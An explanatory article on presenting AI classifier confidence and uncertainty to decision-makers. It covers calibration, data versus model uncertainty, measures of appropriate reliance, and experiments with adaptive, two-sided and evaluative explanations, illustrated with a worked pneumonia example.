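# Explaining confident and uncertain AI predictions to decision-makers

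## What are model confidence and appropriate reliance?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or fraud or no fraud. Hospitals, lenders and employers use classifiers to produce recommendations, which a person then follows or overrides. Most classifiers also produce a probability for each category, and separate software can supply an explanation, usually a list of the facts about the case that most affected the output.

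Two predictions can name the same outcome and still call for different actions. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 95%" can reasonably start treatment, but one who reads "pneumonia, 57%" probably wants another test first. Research on explaining AI predictions has mostly studied the reasons behind the output, while a related body of work studies the model's confidence. Someone acting on a prediction needs both, and researchers need a way to check whether that person makes better decisions as a result.

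### Two patients, one prediction

A hypothetical classifier estimates the probability that a patient has pneumonia from their oxygen level, cough and chest X-ray. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of pneumonia to the probability of no pneumonia. Log-odds of zero mean even chances, and positive values mean pneumonia is more likely than not. The classifier starts from a baseline of -1.0 (a probability of about 27%) and adds a fixed amount for each finding.

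| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | -1.0 | -1.0 |
| Low oxygen | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Cough | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Chest X-ray | +1.4 (shadow) | -1.2 (clear) |
| Total log-odds | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 95% | 57% |

The last row comes from the standard conversion of log-odds $z$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The model predicts pneumonia for both patients. *Confidence* is the probability a model assigns to its own prediction, so it is 95% for Patient A and 57% for Patient B. When there are only two possible outcomes, confidence cannot fall below 50%, because the model would then predict the other outcome. A confidence of 57% is therefore close to the minimum, though a reader used to exam marks might mistake it for a middling score.

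Confidence concerns the top outcome alone. *Predictive entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all the outcomes, and a higher value means a less certain model:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Patient A's prediction has an entropy of about 0.30 bits and Patient B's about 0.98, where the maximum for two outcomes is 1. Entropy gives the same information as confidence on a different scale when there are two outcomes, but it can add information when there are more. A model that splits its probability equally between pneumonia and bronchitis has a confidence of 50% and an entropy of 1 bit; one that gives pneumonia 50% and five other diseases 10% each has the same confidence but an entropy of about 2.2 bits. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) notes that entropy also separates the uncertainty from the prediction, which suits a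 system that refers hard cases to a doctor whatever the diagnosis.

### When 95% means 95%

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of predictions at that confidence that are correct. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 predictions it makes at 95% confidence are correct, as are about 57 of every 100 it makes at 57%. If only 80 of 100 predictions made at 95% were correct, the classifier would be overconfident, and doctors would see 20 errors where the display had led them to expect five.

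A common summary is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose that among 100 patients the classifier made 60 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) were right, and 40 at 57%, of which 24 (60%) were right. The gaps are 15 points and 3 points, and the weighted average is about 10 points.

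A low calibration error does not make a model useful. If 27% of all patients have pneumonia, a classifier that assigns every patient a probability of 27% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't. Calibration also describes groups of predictions, so a doctor cannot use it to identify which 43 of the 100 uncertain predictions are wrong. It is also specific to a population, which is why Bhatt and colleagues recommend measuring it on data not used in training, perhaps from other hospitals in their medical example.

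Raw model probabilities often fail this test. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop with 33 participants from research, industry, law and policy, cites work from 2017 and 2019 on deep learning models. That work found that the highest class probability poorly matched the true chance of being right, and that probabilities were unreliable for cases unlike those in the training data. A more recent review of 92 papers, *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026), still counts unfamiliar cases among the sources of uncertainty, including sparse regions of the data and shifts between training and use.

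### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A probability near 50% can reflect an ambiguous patient or an ignorant model, and the remedy depends on which.

*Data uncertainty*, also called aleatoric, comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself. Some people with low oxygen, a cough and a clear X-ray have pneumonia and others have something else. More records of the same kind would not tell them apart, but a different measurement, such as a more reliable clinical test, might. *Model uncertainty*, also called epistemic, comes from too little or unsuitable training data. If the hospital had records of only a few patients with low oxygen and a clear X-ray, the -1.2 in the table would be a rough estimate, and more records of such patients would make it more precise.

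To measure the two separately, engineers need more than one plausible model. One method is an ensemble: they train several versions of the classifier in different ways and compare the outputs for the same patient. The entropy of the averaged probabilities then splits into two parts, in a decomposition that Bhatt and colleagues set out:

$$\text{predictive entropy} = \text{average entropy of the versions} + \text{mutual information}$$

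The average entropy measures data uncertainty. The mutual information measures model uncertainty, because it grows as the versions' predictions differ more. If two versions both give Patient B a probability of 57%, the mutual information is zero and all 0.98 bits are data uncertainty. If one version gives 95% and the other 20%, the average is still about 57% and the total about 0.98 bits, but only 0.50 bits are data uncertainty. The remaining 0.48 bits are model uncertainty, because the two predictions differ even though both versions fit the records about equally well.

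The predictive entropy of a single fixed model captures only data uncertainty, because there are no other versions of the model to compare its predictions with. The same is true of the invented classifier, which would still display 57% even if its -1.2 were based on six patients.

(Usage varies. Förster and colleagues apply "data uncertainty" to defects in the records, such as inaccurate, outdated or missing values. That overlaps with the aleatoric sense without matching it.)

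### Attributions and counterfactuals

A *feature* is one input to the model, such as the oxygen level. A *feature attribution* is a score for how much a feature pushed the model towards or away from its prediction. In the invented classifier, the attributions are the entries in the table: for Patient B, low oxygen +1.6, cough +0.9, X-ray -1.2. Most models in use are not simple sums like this, and tools such as LIME estimate the scores by varying the input and recording how the output changes. For text, designers often highlight the influential words. One participant in the 2020 workshop objected that nobody can be sure an explanation computed after the fact matches what happens inside the model. This objection applies to any estimated attribution.

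This kind of attribution measures how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Uncertainty attribution measures how much each feature raised or lowered the model's *uncertainty*, and it uses different methods. For example, an interface that listed only the two strongest supporting features for Patient B would show low oxygen and cough but omit the clear X-ray that lowered the confidence to 57%.

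A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input that would have given a different prediction or confidence. If Patient A had a clear X-ray, the log-odds would fall from 2.9 to 0.3, so Patient B is in effect a counterfactual for Patient A. If Patient A instead had no cough, and we assume that the absence of a cough contributes nothing, the log-odds would fall to 2.0 and the model would still predict pneumonia, with 88% confidence. The same change would lower Patient B's log-odds to -0.6 and flip the prediction to no pneumonia, with 65% confidence.

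### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

To find out whether any of this helps the doctor, researchers measure trust and reliance, which are easy to confuse. *Trust* is a person's attitude towards the system, usually measured by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the person does with the advice, measured by observing their behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, say that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

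Stated trust and actual reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions using AI advice, explanations and underlying evidence, then rated their trust in the system and their intention to rely on it. Their scores correlated with how often they followed the advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the evidence more tended to give the system lower scores. Higher reported trust after an interface change is therefore not enough to show that people made different or better decisions.

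*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that they measured it in several ways. Ten compared only the person's final decision with the advice, while ten others also considered what the person thought before seeing the advice.

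The person's first opinion changes the verdict. Suppose a doctor would have missed a pneumonia anyway, the AI also misses it, and the final diagnosis is wrong. Judged by the final decision alone, that is overreliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a decision before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases in which the advice contradicts the first decision. They compute two ratios:

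$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{initially wrong, right advice, finally right}}{\text{initially wrong, right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{initially right, wrong advice, finally right}}{\text{initially right, wrong advice}}$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people adopt correct advice when their initial answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep a correct initial answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad does well on both.

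A 2023 experiment shows why it helps to measure reliance with two numbers instead of one. In it, 200 people recruited online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a conventional text classifier that was right 86% of the time on the full task. Half the participants also saw LIME highlights on the influential words. RAIR, the rate at which people switched from a wrong initial answer to correct advice, was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR, the rate at which people kept a correct initial answer when the advice was wrong, barely moved, from 71.9% to 69.5%. People took more of the good advice without clearly taking more of the bad, which couldn't be seen from a count of how often they agreed with the classifier.

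This method requires people to make a first decision without the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workflows don't include this step, and that it may anchor people to their first decision. Most of the evidence also comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It applied RAIR and RSR to 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions with AI advice.

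### Why a general drop in reliance is not an improvement

Whether caution helps users depends on which AI predictions they are cautious about, but people who worry about overreliance tend to welcome anything that makes users more cautious.

Take a task with two possible answers in which the AI is right in 70% of cases. A person ends up correct by agreeing with right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

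$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7 \times a_{\text{right}} + 0.3 \times (1 - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is the rate of agreement when the AI is right and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ the rate when it is wrong. Start with a person who agrees 90% of the time when the AI is right and 80% when it is wrong, and then change the interface in one of two ways.

| | Agreement when AI is right | Agreement when AI is wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
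|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 80% | 87% | 69% |
| Uniform drop of 15 points | 75% | 65% | 72% | 63% |
| Selective change | 88% | 50% | 77% | 77% |

The uniform drop reduces overreliance by 15 points but makes decisions worse, because the AI's advice is right more often than it is wrong. Each one-point drop in agreement loses 0.7 points of accuracy where the advice is right and gains only 0.3 where it is wrong. The selective change barely reduces agreement with right advice, and it raises accuracy above the 70% that the AI would reach alone. Overall agreement and overreliance fall in both rows, so neither measure alone would show that the uniform drop made decisions worse.

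Schoeffer and colleagues use the same 70% figure to separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. Someone who agrees with 7 out of 10 recommendations has 100% accuracy if those are the 7 right ones, but 40% if they include all 3 wrong ones.

Accuracy treats all errors as equal, but in medicine they seldom are. If following wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting right advice, a blanket drop in reliance can be worthwhile. With the numbers above, it is worthwhile only when the harm is more than 2.3 times as great (0.7 divided by 0.3), and a designer who assumes such a ratio should say so and defend it.

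Appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without natural-language explanations. Overall appropriate reliance was higher with explanations, by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when it broke the advice into parts. But the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). When an AI is right more often than not, a general rise in agreement is enough to increase appropriate reliance.

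The hotel-review experiment avoids the problem by using 8 reviews on which the AI was right and 8 on which it was wrong, so a uniform shift in agreement cancels out. More experiments could do this, but their participants would see an AI that errs far more often than the real one.

### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

A selective change requires people to stop agreeing with the AI where it is wrong, but nobody knows where that is when the decision is made. Calibrated confidence helps by indicating which predictions are more likely to be wrong. Among 100 well-calibrated predictions like Patient A's and 100 like Patient B's, about 48 will be wrong, and about 43 of those will be predictions like Patient B's.

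Developers had mostly treated transparency as giving reasons for a model's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues argued for showing uncertainty as well, because reasons alone may not let a doctor gauge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the case at hand. They argued that a doctor who treats all predictions alike will rely too much on the weak ones and too little on the strong ones. At the 2020 workshop, a participant from a healthcare organisation pointed out that medicine understands some diseases better than others. The workshop report argued that clinicians therefore need to know how confident a diagnostic model is, and that ideally they should themselves set the threshold at which it can safely suggest a rare disease.

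A probability, unlike a bare label, lets people take into account how harmful each kind of error is. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The least harmful policy on average is to report cancer whenever its probability exceeds about 1%. The system should therefore report cancer even for a patient whom the model labels "healthy" with 97% confidence, because that leaves a 3% chance of cancer. Alternatively, the system can decline to predict when its uncertainty exceeds a limit and refer the case to a doctor with the probabilities.

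Low confidence is a poor reason to reject a prediction outright, though. A calibrated prediction with 57% confidence is right 57% of the time, so a doctor who reversed every prediction like Patient B's would be correct only 43% of the time. Doctors can use the confidence level to decide which predictions deserve a second look, but that look helps only if they can add something, such as an examination, a history or another test. Bhatt and colleagues also foresaw that a poorly designed display could do harm. If the error margins around a cancer prediction are so wide that many healthy patients seem to be possible early cases, doctors may override the model every time, an extreme form of the uniform drop.

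As of 2020, few experiments had tested whether displaying a model's confidence improves decisions in practice. Designers have also been slow to adopt the idea. Förster and colleagues report in 2026 that traditional explanation methods still often leave out uncertainty, and that researchers mostly study uncertainty in the data, the model, the explanation method and the human user separately.

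## What should an explanation show when the model is confident, and when it is not?

A designer can use the model's confidence to choose which reasons to display. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple rule in which the interface explains only the predicted class when confidence is above a threshold, and also explains the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability, when confidence is below it. The paper called this *adaptive explanation*, a term that fits any explanation whose content depends on the model's confidence in the case at hand. The idea came from how an efficient human assistant works, arguing for alternatives only when unsure of a recommendation.

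Bansal and colleagues set their threshold at about 89% in two of their tasks. With that threshold, the doctor would see low oxygen, cough and the shadow on the X-ray for Patient A (95%). For Patient B (57%), the doctor would see low oxygen and cough as reasons for pneumonia, and the clear X-ray as a reason against it. The reason against pneumonia is useful because it gives the doctor something specific to check.

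A prediction can be uncertain even when no evidence supports the alternative, and the rule doesn't allow for this. Without the cough, the prediction for Patient A would have a confidence of 88%, just under the threshold, but none of the findings would count against pneumonia. There would only be less evidence for it. Software that must fill a "reasons against" column would then leave it blank or list something trivial. The case for the second most likely diagnosis also wouldn't reveal that the training data contained few similar patients. In such cases, it may be better to explain the uncertainty itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested this kind of explanation in fact-checking.

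With more than two classes, the evidence against pneumonia and the evidence for bronchitis become different lists, and a third disease may matter too. The display can also mislead readers about the model's confidence. For questions with four possible answers, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the top two added up to 100%. On that scale, a model that gave one answer 40% and the other three 20% each would appear to be 67% confident.

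### The 2021 experiment

In the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, explanations had improved people's decisions, but the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers in the United States and kept about 100 per condition after screening. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of either beers or books, were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

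| Condition | What participants saw besides the case |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | Nothing |
| Confidence only | The AI's answer and its confidence |
| One-sided | The same, plus reasons for the AI's answer |
| Two-sided | The same, plus reasons for the AI's answer and for the runner-up |
| Adaptive | One-sided above the threshold, two-sided below it |

For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted words selected by LIME. An additional adaptive condition used phrases a researcher had picked by hand, in case poor explanations were the problem. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote all the arguments. Participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and earned more for accuracy.

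In the review tasks, the threshold was the median confidence, 89.2% for beer and 88.9% for books, which put 25 reviews on each side. In each task, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 confident reviews and 18 of the 25 uncertain ones, so a rule that encouraged doubt in the uncertain half at least covered 7 of the AI's 8 errors.

Adaptive explanations did not produce significantly different accuracy from showing only the AI's answer and confidence on beer reviews (p = .31), book reviews (p = .28) or LSAT questions (p = .87). On the beer reviews, people who saw only the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without assistance. People shown one-sided explanations were right 88% of the time. Hand-picked phrases did no better than phrases selected by LIME.

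Some effects don't show up in these averages. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, one-sided explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who saw adaptive explanations agreed with uncertain advice less often than people who saw one-sided explanations of the same cases. The designers wanted this effect, but they call the result only "suggestive evidence".

On the beer reviews, 70% of people rated the AI's assistance useful when it came with hand-picked adaptive explanations, compared with 57% when it came with confidence alone. But they were no more accurate with the explanations than with confidence alone.

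A later experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), also suggests that explanations in general can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when the explanation appeared.

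### Why doubting the AI was not enough

Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. The AI was highly confident in some of its wrong answers, and nothing on the screen helped people find them. When the AI was uncertain, people who doubted it still had to work out the right answer, and the argument for its second choice may not have helped them.

Confident errors can't explain much in the review tasks, because the AI made only one in 50 reviews, and catching it would have added 2 percentage points to accuracy. Catching all seven errors in the uncertain half would have added 14 points. To do that, people had to reject the AI's answer on those 7 reviews and accept it on the other 18.

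Suppose that seeing the runner-up's case makes people reject an extra share $g$ of the wrong advice and an extra share $l$ of the right advice. With two possible answers, the expected change in the number of correct decisions is

$$7g - 18l$$

People gain only if $g$ is more than about 2.6 times $l$. Someone who became equally suspicious of all 25 predictions would do worse, for the same reason that a uniform drop in reliance does harm. The requirement is stricter on the LSAT, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one from the three that remain.

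Adaptive explanations therefore need to do more than make people agree less often with predictions below the confidence threshold. They must also help people distinguish among those uncertain cases, and much of the information in the confidence score has already been used to separate them from the confident ones.

### Does evidence for both sides help people discriminate?

An earlier paper, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), tested explanations of uncertain predictions. It used 100 Amazon reviews and 100 abstracts of scientific papers on which a neural network's confidence was below 70%. The network had misclassified half of each set. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and up to three fragments of text for the prediction and three against it, and had to guess the text's true class without seeing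 the whole text. Across this and two other tasks, 367 crowdworkers judged reviews and 121 people with university training judged abstracts.

A correct guess scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and a wrong guess scored -1 or -0.5. The researchers compared nine ways of choosing the fragments, two of them random. Average scores ran from -0.03 to 0.10 on the reviews and from -0.11 to 0.17 on the abstracts. On the reviews, every method scored around 0.5 when the network was right and around -0.5 when it was wrong, as you would expect if people mostly went along with its prediction. Random words scored 0.05 on the reviews, not significantly below the best method's 0.10.

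Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did poorly because it found convincing fragments for both sides and so left people undecided. The method that did fairly well on both sets was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that traces the output back through the network to short phrases. It often gave unconvincing reasons for wrong predictions, which helped people see the mistake.

For one abstract, the network gave physics a probability of 48% and computer science, the right answer, 7%. That leaves 45% for mathematics, so an interface that showed evidence for the top two classes would have supported two wrong answers. But the fragments offered in support of physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning, and the participant confidently chose computer science. That phrase was useful because it was a bad reason to predict physics, and an explanation of the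 predicted class alone could also have shown it.

Hiding the text makes this a test of the explanation alone. A doctor can also examine the patient, and would probably do better with the same fragments than these participants did.

Both experiments showed people the model's confidence or probabilities. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, did not, so their results bear on whether an explanation can convey uncertainty without a number. Their final online sample had 659 people who each classified one handwritten digit and 665 who each judged whether one restaurant or business review was good, average or bad. Participants saw a neural network's advice with no explanation, with similar training examples, with highlights on the influential parts of the image or text, or with explicit reasons. For the reviews, the explicit reasons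 were weighted lists of words for and against each rating. The researchers sorted cases by the network's uncertainty, which they measured by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and calculating the predictive entropy of the results.

People could hardly tell when the AI was uncertain. They rated it "very confident" on 84% of the digits where its uncertainty was low and 78% of those where it was high. For reviews, the figures were 86% and 78%.

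Compared with advice without an explanation, the highlights had the undesirable effect of making people more likely to agree with an uncertain AI and less likely to agree with a confident one. The odds of agreeing with an uncertain AI rose about fivefold for both digits and reviews, while the odds of agreeing with a confident AI fell by about 70% for digits and 60% for reviews. The weighted lists, which resemble a permanent two-sided explanation, also raised agreement with an uncertain AI on the reviews, by a factor of about 2.7.

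These figures call for some caution because the researchers used different cases for each explanation style. The result for highlighted digits with a confident AI comes from only four images, and peculiarities of those images could account for part of it. The researchers also made the AI wrong in half the cases at both levels of uncertainty, so agreeing more with an uncertain AI was not necessarily a mistake. These limitations do not easily explain the ratings, however. An explanation from an uncertain model does not look uncertain, and Cau and colleagues recommend that interfaces show the uncertainty separately.

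The weighted lists may seem to contradict the 2021 result, in which two-sided explanations lowered agreement, because the comparisons differ. The 2021 study compared two-sided explanations with one-sided ones, and everyone with AI help saw the confidence score. Compared with no explanation, even a balanced one may make advice look better supported.

### Learning which explanation to show

A fixed rule treats all users alike, although an expert and a beginner may need different help with the same uncertain prediction. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) replaced the rule with software that learned from each person's results. They used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word, hardest clues first, and players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. An AI guesser displayed its best current answer, and a second program, the selector,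 could add a list of the top five guesses with their confidence scores, similar past questions, highlights on important words, and a colour that recommended answering or waiting.

The selector had twenty possible combinations to choose from. Before each question, it estimated how well the player would do with each one, using the guesser's confidence, the gap between the guesser's top guesses and the player's record so far. It then picked one, observed the score and updated the estimates. Because it could not learn about combinations it never tried, it sometimes had to test less promising ones. Statisticians call this trade-off a bandit problem. Earlier correct answers scored more, with 0.3 points for one given halfway through a question and 0.05 for one given at the end.

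Twenty trivia enthusiasts played 144 questions in a live tournament, and 20 crowdworkers answered 60 questions each on their own. In both groups, players with selected explanations had the highest average score of all those with AI help. With these explanations, the enthusiasts also beat the AI playing alone. The crowdworkers only matched it, and did slightly better than crowdworkers who always saw every explanation. The crowdworker ranking is weak evidence, because 20 people were spread over five conditions and each average comes from about four of them.

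At first the selector favoured the list of alternative guesses, perhaps because it was the easiest format to read. After about 60 questions, it ranked highlights first, similar questions second and alternatives last. This is some evidence against a rule that mainly adds the runner-up, though a list of rival answers with scores gives less information than an argument for one of them. The selector also had to choose a format at the start of each question, so it couldn't switch as the guesser grew more confident.

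A doctor who uses a system a few times a week would take months to get through sixty questions. During that time, the software would still be partly testing its explanations, and most hospitals would not know for days whether a decision had been right.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests that in human-AI question answering, the quality of the explanation matters more than the confidence score beside it. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

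### Giving both sides every time

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems stop making recommendations. In what he calls *evaluative AI*, the system presents the plausible options with evidence for and against each, and the person decides. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, "recommend and defend", and illustrates evaluative AI with a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions, then lists the findings that support and contradict each one that remains, perhaps melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis.

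This keeps the same format for confident and uncertain cases, but someone must still set the probability below which the system drops a condition from the list. Melanoma may be the most important condition to keep, even at a probability of 3%.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea on 290 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, with some words chosen to mislead. The AI support used GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had prepared to be right 70% of the time. Some participants had no AI support, while others received a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues, or a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives. The evaluative group explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation.

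Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the evaluative group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain recommendation.

The difference lay in the kind of error. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two situations from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. The evidence threshold is

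$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of present themes that people reported, $F$ is the share of absent themes that they reported by mistake, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $c$ means that people demand more evidence. Compared with unaided participants, a plain recommendation lowered $c$ by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. In the evaluative group the difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

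Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, because accuracy alone would not reveal it. Whether it is harmful depends on the task. Their statistical model put the baseline at 1.16, which is very cautious, so a drop of 0.34 moved people towards neutral. A lower threshold means more false accusations in a criminal investigation, which is the example they use, but it might be an improvement in screening for a treatable disease. Evaluative AI kept people's standards of evidence close to their unaided level, but they took about two-thirds longer than with a plain recommendation.

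That drawback seems hard to justify for a routine prediction at 99% confidence and much easier to justify for a close call. A designer could combine the two approaches and withhold the recommendation only when confidence falls below a threshold. The system could also respond to the user's answer instead of the model's confidence. One design in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) highlights the features that count against the user's preferred answer. Bansal and colleagues had suggested a similar AI that explains why its answer might be wrong even when it agrees with the user, to catch confident errors that a threshold would miss.

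### Where to put the threshold

The median is a convenient threshold for an experiment because it gives equal numbers of cases in each format. It makes less sense in practice because it marks half of all predictions as uncertain however good the model is. Even with a classifier that is 99% accurate, users would see evidence against half of its predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead used a fixed threshold of 70%, but 70% confidence means a 70% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated. For tasks with many possible answers, the gap between the top two may be a better measure. Feng and Boyd-Graber used a colour signal in their game to recommend answering when this gap exceeded 0.05, after rescaling the scores of the top five guesses.

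None of these choices starts from what the extra information does to the reader. The calculation for the uncertain reviews can be turned into a rule that does. If a prediction has calibrated confidence $p$ and there are two possible outcomes, showing the runner-up's case improves the decision on average when $(1-p)g$ exceeds $pl$, that is, when

$$p < \frac{g}{g + l}$$

Suppose a pilot study finds that showing the opposing case leads people to reject an extra 30% of wrong advice and an extra 10% of right advice. The threshold is then 75%. If it leads them to reject an extra 20% of both, the threshold is 50%, so the opposing case should never appear when there are only two outcomes. If following wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, $g$ counts three times and the 75% threshold in the first example rises to 90%.

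The formula leaves out reading time and treats $g$ and $l$ as constant across confidence levels, which is probably not quite true. But it shows that the right threshold depends on the users and the quality of the explanations as well as the model. Bansal and colleagues left the search for a better threshold to future work.

Users may also have their own thresholds. Of the 90 participants in the 2021 study whose written comments mentioned using the confidence score, 27% described a cut-off below which they tended to distrust the AI. The cut-offs averaged 83% for the beer reviews and 90% for the LSAT, and one was as low as 65%. Someone with a 65% cut-off would have accepted a prediction made with 80% confidence, and may be puzzled when the AI shows reasons against it.

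Any single threshold also makes similar cases look different. Two beer reviews at 89.1% and 89.3% confidence carry practically the same risk of error, but only the one at 89.1% would have highlights in a second colour. Users who notice the pattern can treat the second colour as a warning and never read the words it highlights. The lower agreement in the 2021 experiment could have come from the warning, the words or both. A comparison with the experiment's permanent two-sided condition could separate these effects, because below the threshold that condition displayed the same content without the change of format. Bansal and colleagues emphasise the comparison with one-sided explanations, which mixes the two effects.

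The absence of a warning also has an effect. Bansal and colleagues mention a theory from psychology that people assume a speaker is truthful until something makes them suspicious. Under an adaptive rule, when the model is confident but wrong, people see only arguments for its answer and nothing to make them suspicious.

A less drastic design would always include a line for the strongest reason against the prediction, and add detail as confidence falls. For Patient B, that line would show the clear X-ray. For Patient A, it would state that no finding points away from pneumonia, which the doctor could check against the patient.

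## Which features make the model uncertain?

For Patient B, the model's probability of pneumonia is close to 50% because the findings conflict. The clear X-ray is the strongest reason against pneumonia, but the low oxygen raises the probability. Both contribute to the uncertainty, and removing the findings on either side would make the model more certain. Without the low oxygen, for example, it would predict no pneumonia with 79% confidence.

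An ordinary feature attribution doesn't show which features make the model uncertain. It gives low oxygen a score of +1.6, which correctly measures its support for pneumonia, but a reader would naturally assume that a supporting finding also makes the model more confident. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) describes how the same feature can both drive a prediction and make it uncertain. For example, a model of house prices relies heavily on size. When a house is far larger than most in the training data, its size still strongly affects the predicted price, but it also makes that prediction uncertain.

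A feature can also affect the uncertainty and get no score at all. In an example from Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, an outcome $Y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$:

$$Y \sim \mathcal{N}(X, Z^2)$$

The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, so an ordinary attribution assigns all the importance to $X$ and none to $Z$. But $Z$ determines how far the outcome is likely to be from the prediction, so someone deciding how much to trust the prediction would look at $Z$ first.

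### Two answers for Patient B

The simplest way to measure a feature's effect on uncertainty is to remove the feature and recalculate the entropy. In the invented classifier, removing a finding sets its contribution to zero.

| Finding removed | Log-odds | Probability of pneumonia | Entropy (bits) | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 57% | 0.984 | |
| Chest X-ray | 1.5 | 82% | 0.685 | -0.299 |
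| Low oxygen | -1.3 | 21% | 0.749 | -0.235 |
| Cough | -0.6 | 35% | 0.938 | -0.046 |

Removing any one of the three findings lowers the entropy, and removing the X-ray lowers it most. By this measure, all three findings add to the model's uncertainty, and the X-ray adds the most.

Shapley values give a different answer, in which the X-ray lowered the uncertainty. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the findings and the payoff is the entropy. With no findings, the probability is 27% and the entropy is 0.840 bits. Averaging the change from adding each finding over all six possible orders gives about +0.137 bits for oxygen, +0.073 for the cough and -0.066 for the X-ray. These add up to 0.144 bits, the rise in entropy from 0.840 with no findings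 to 0.984 with all three.

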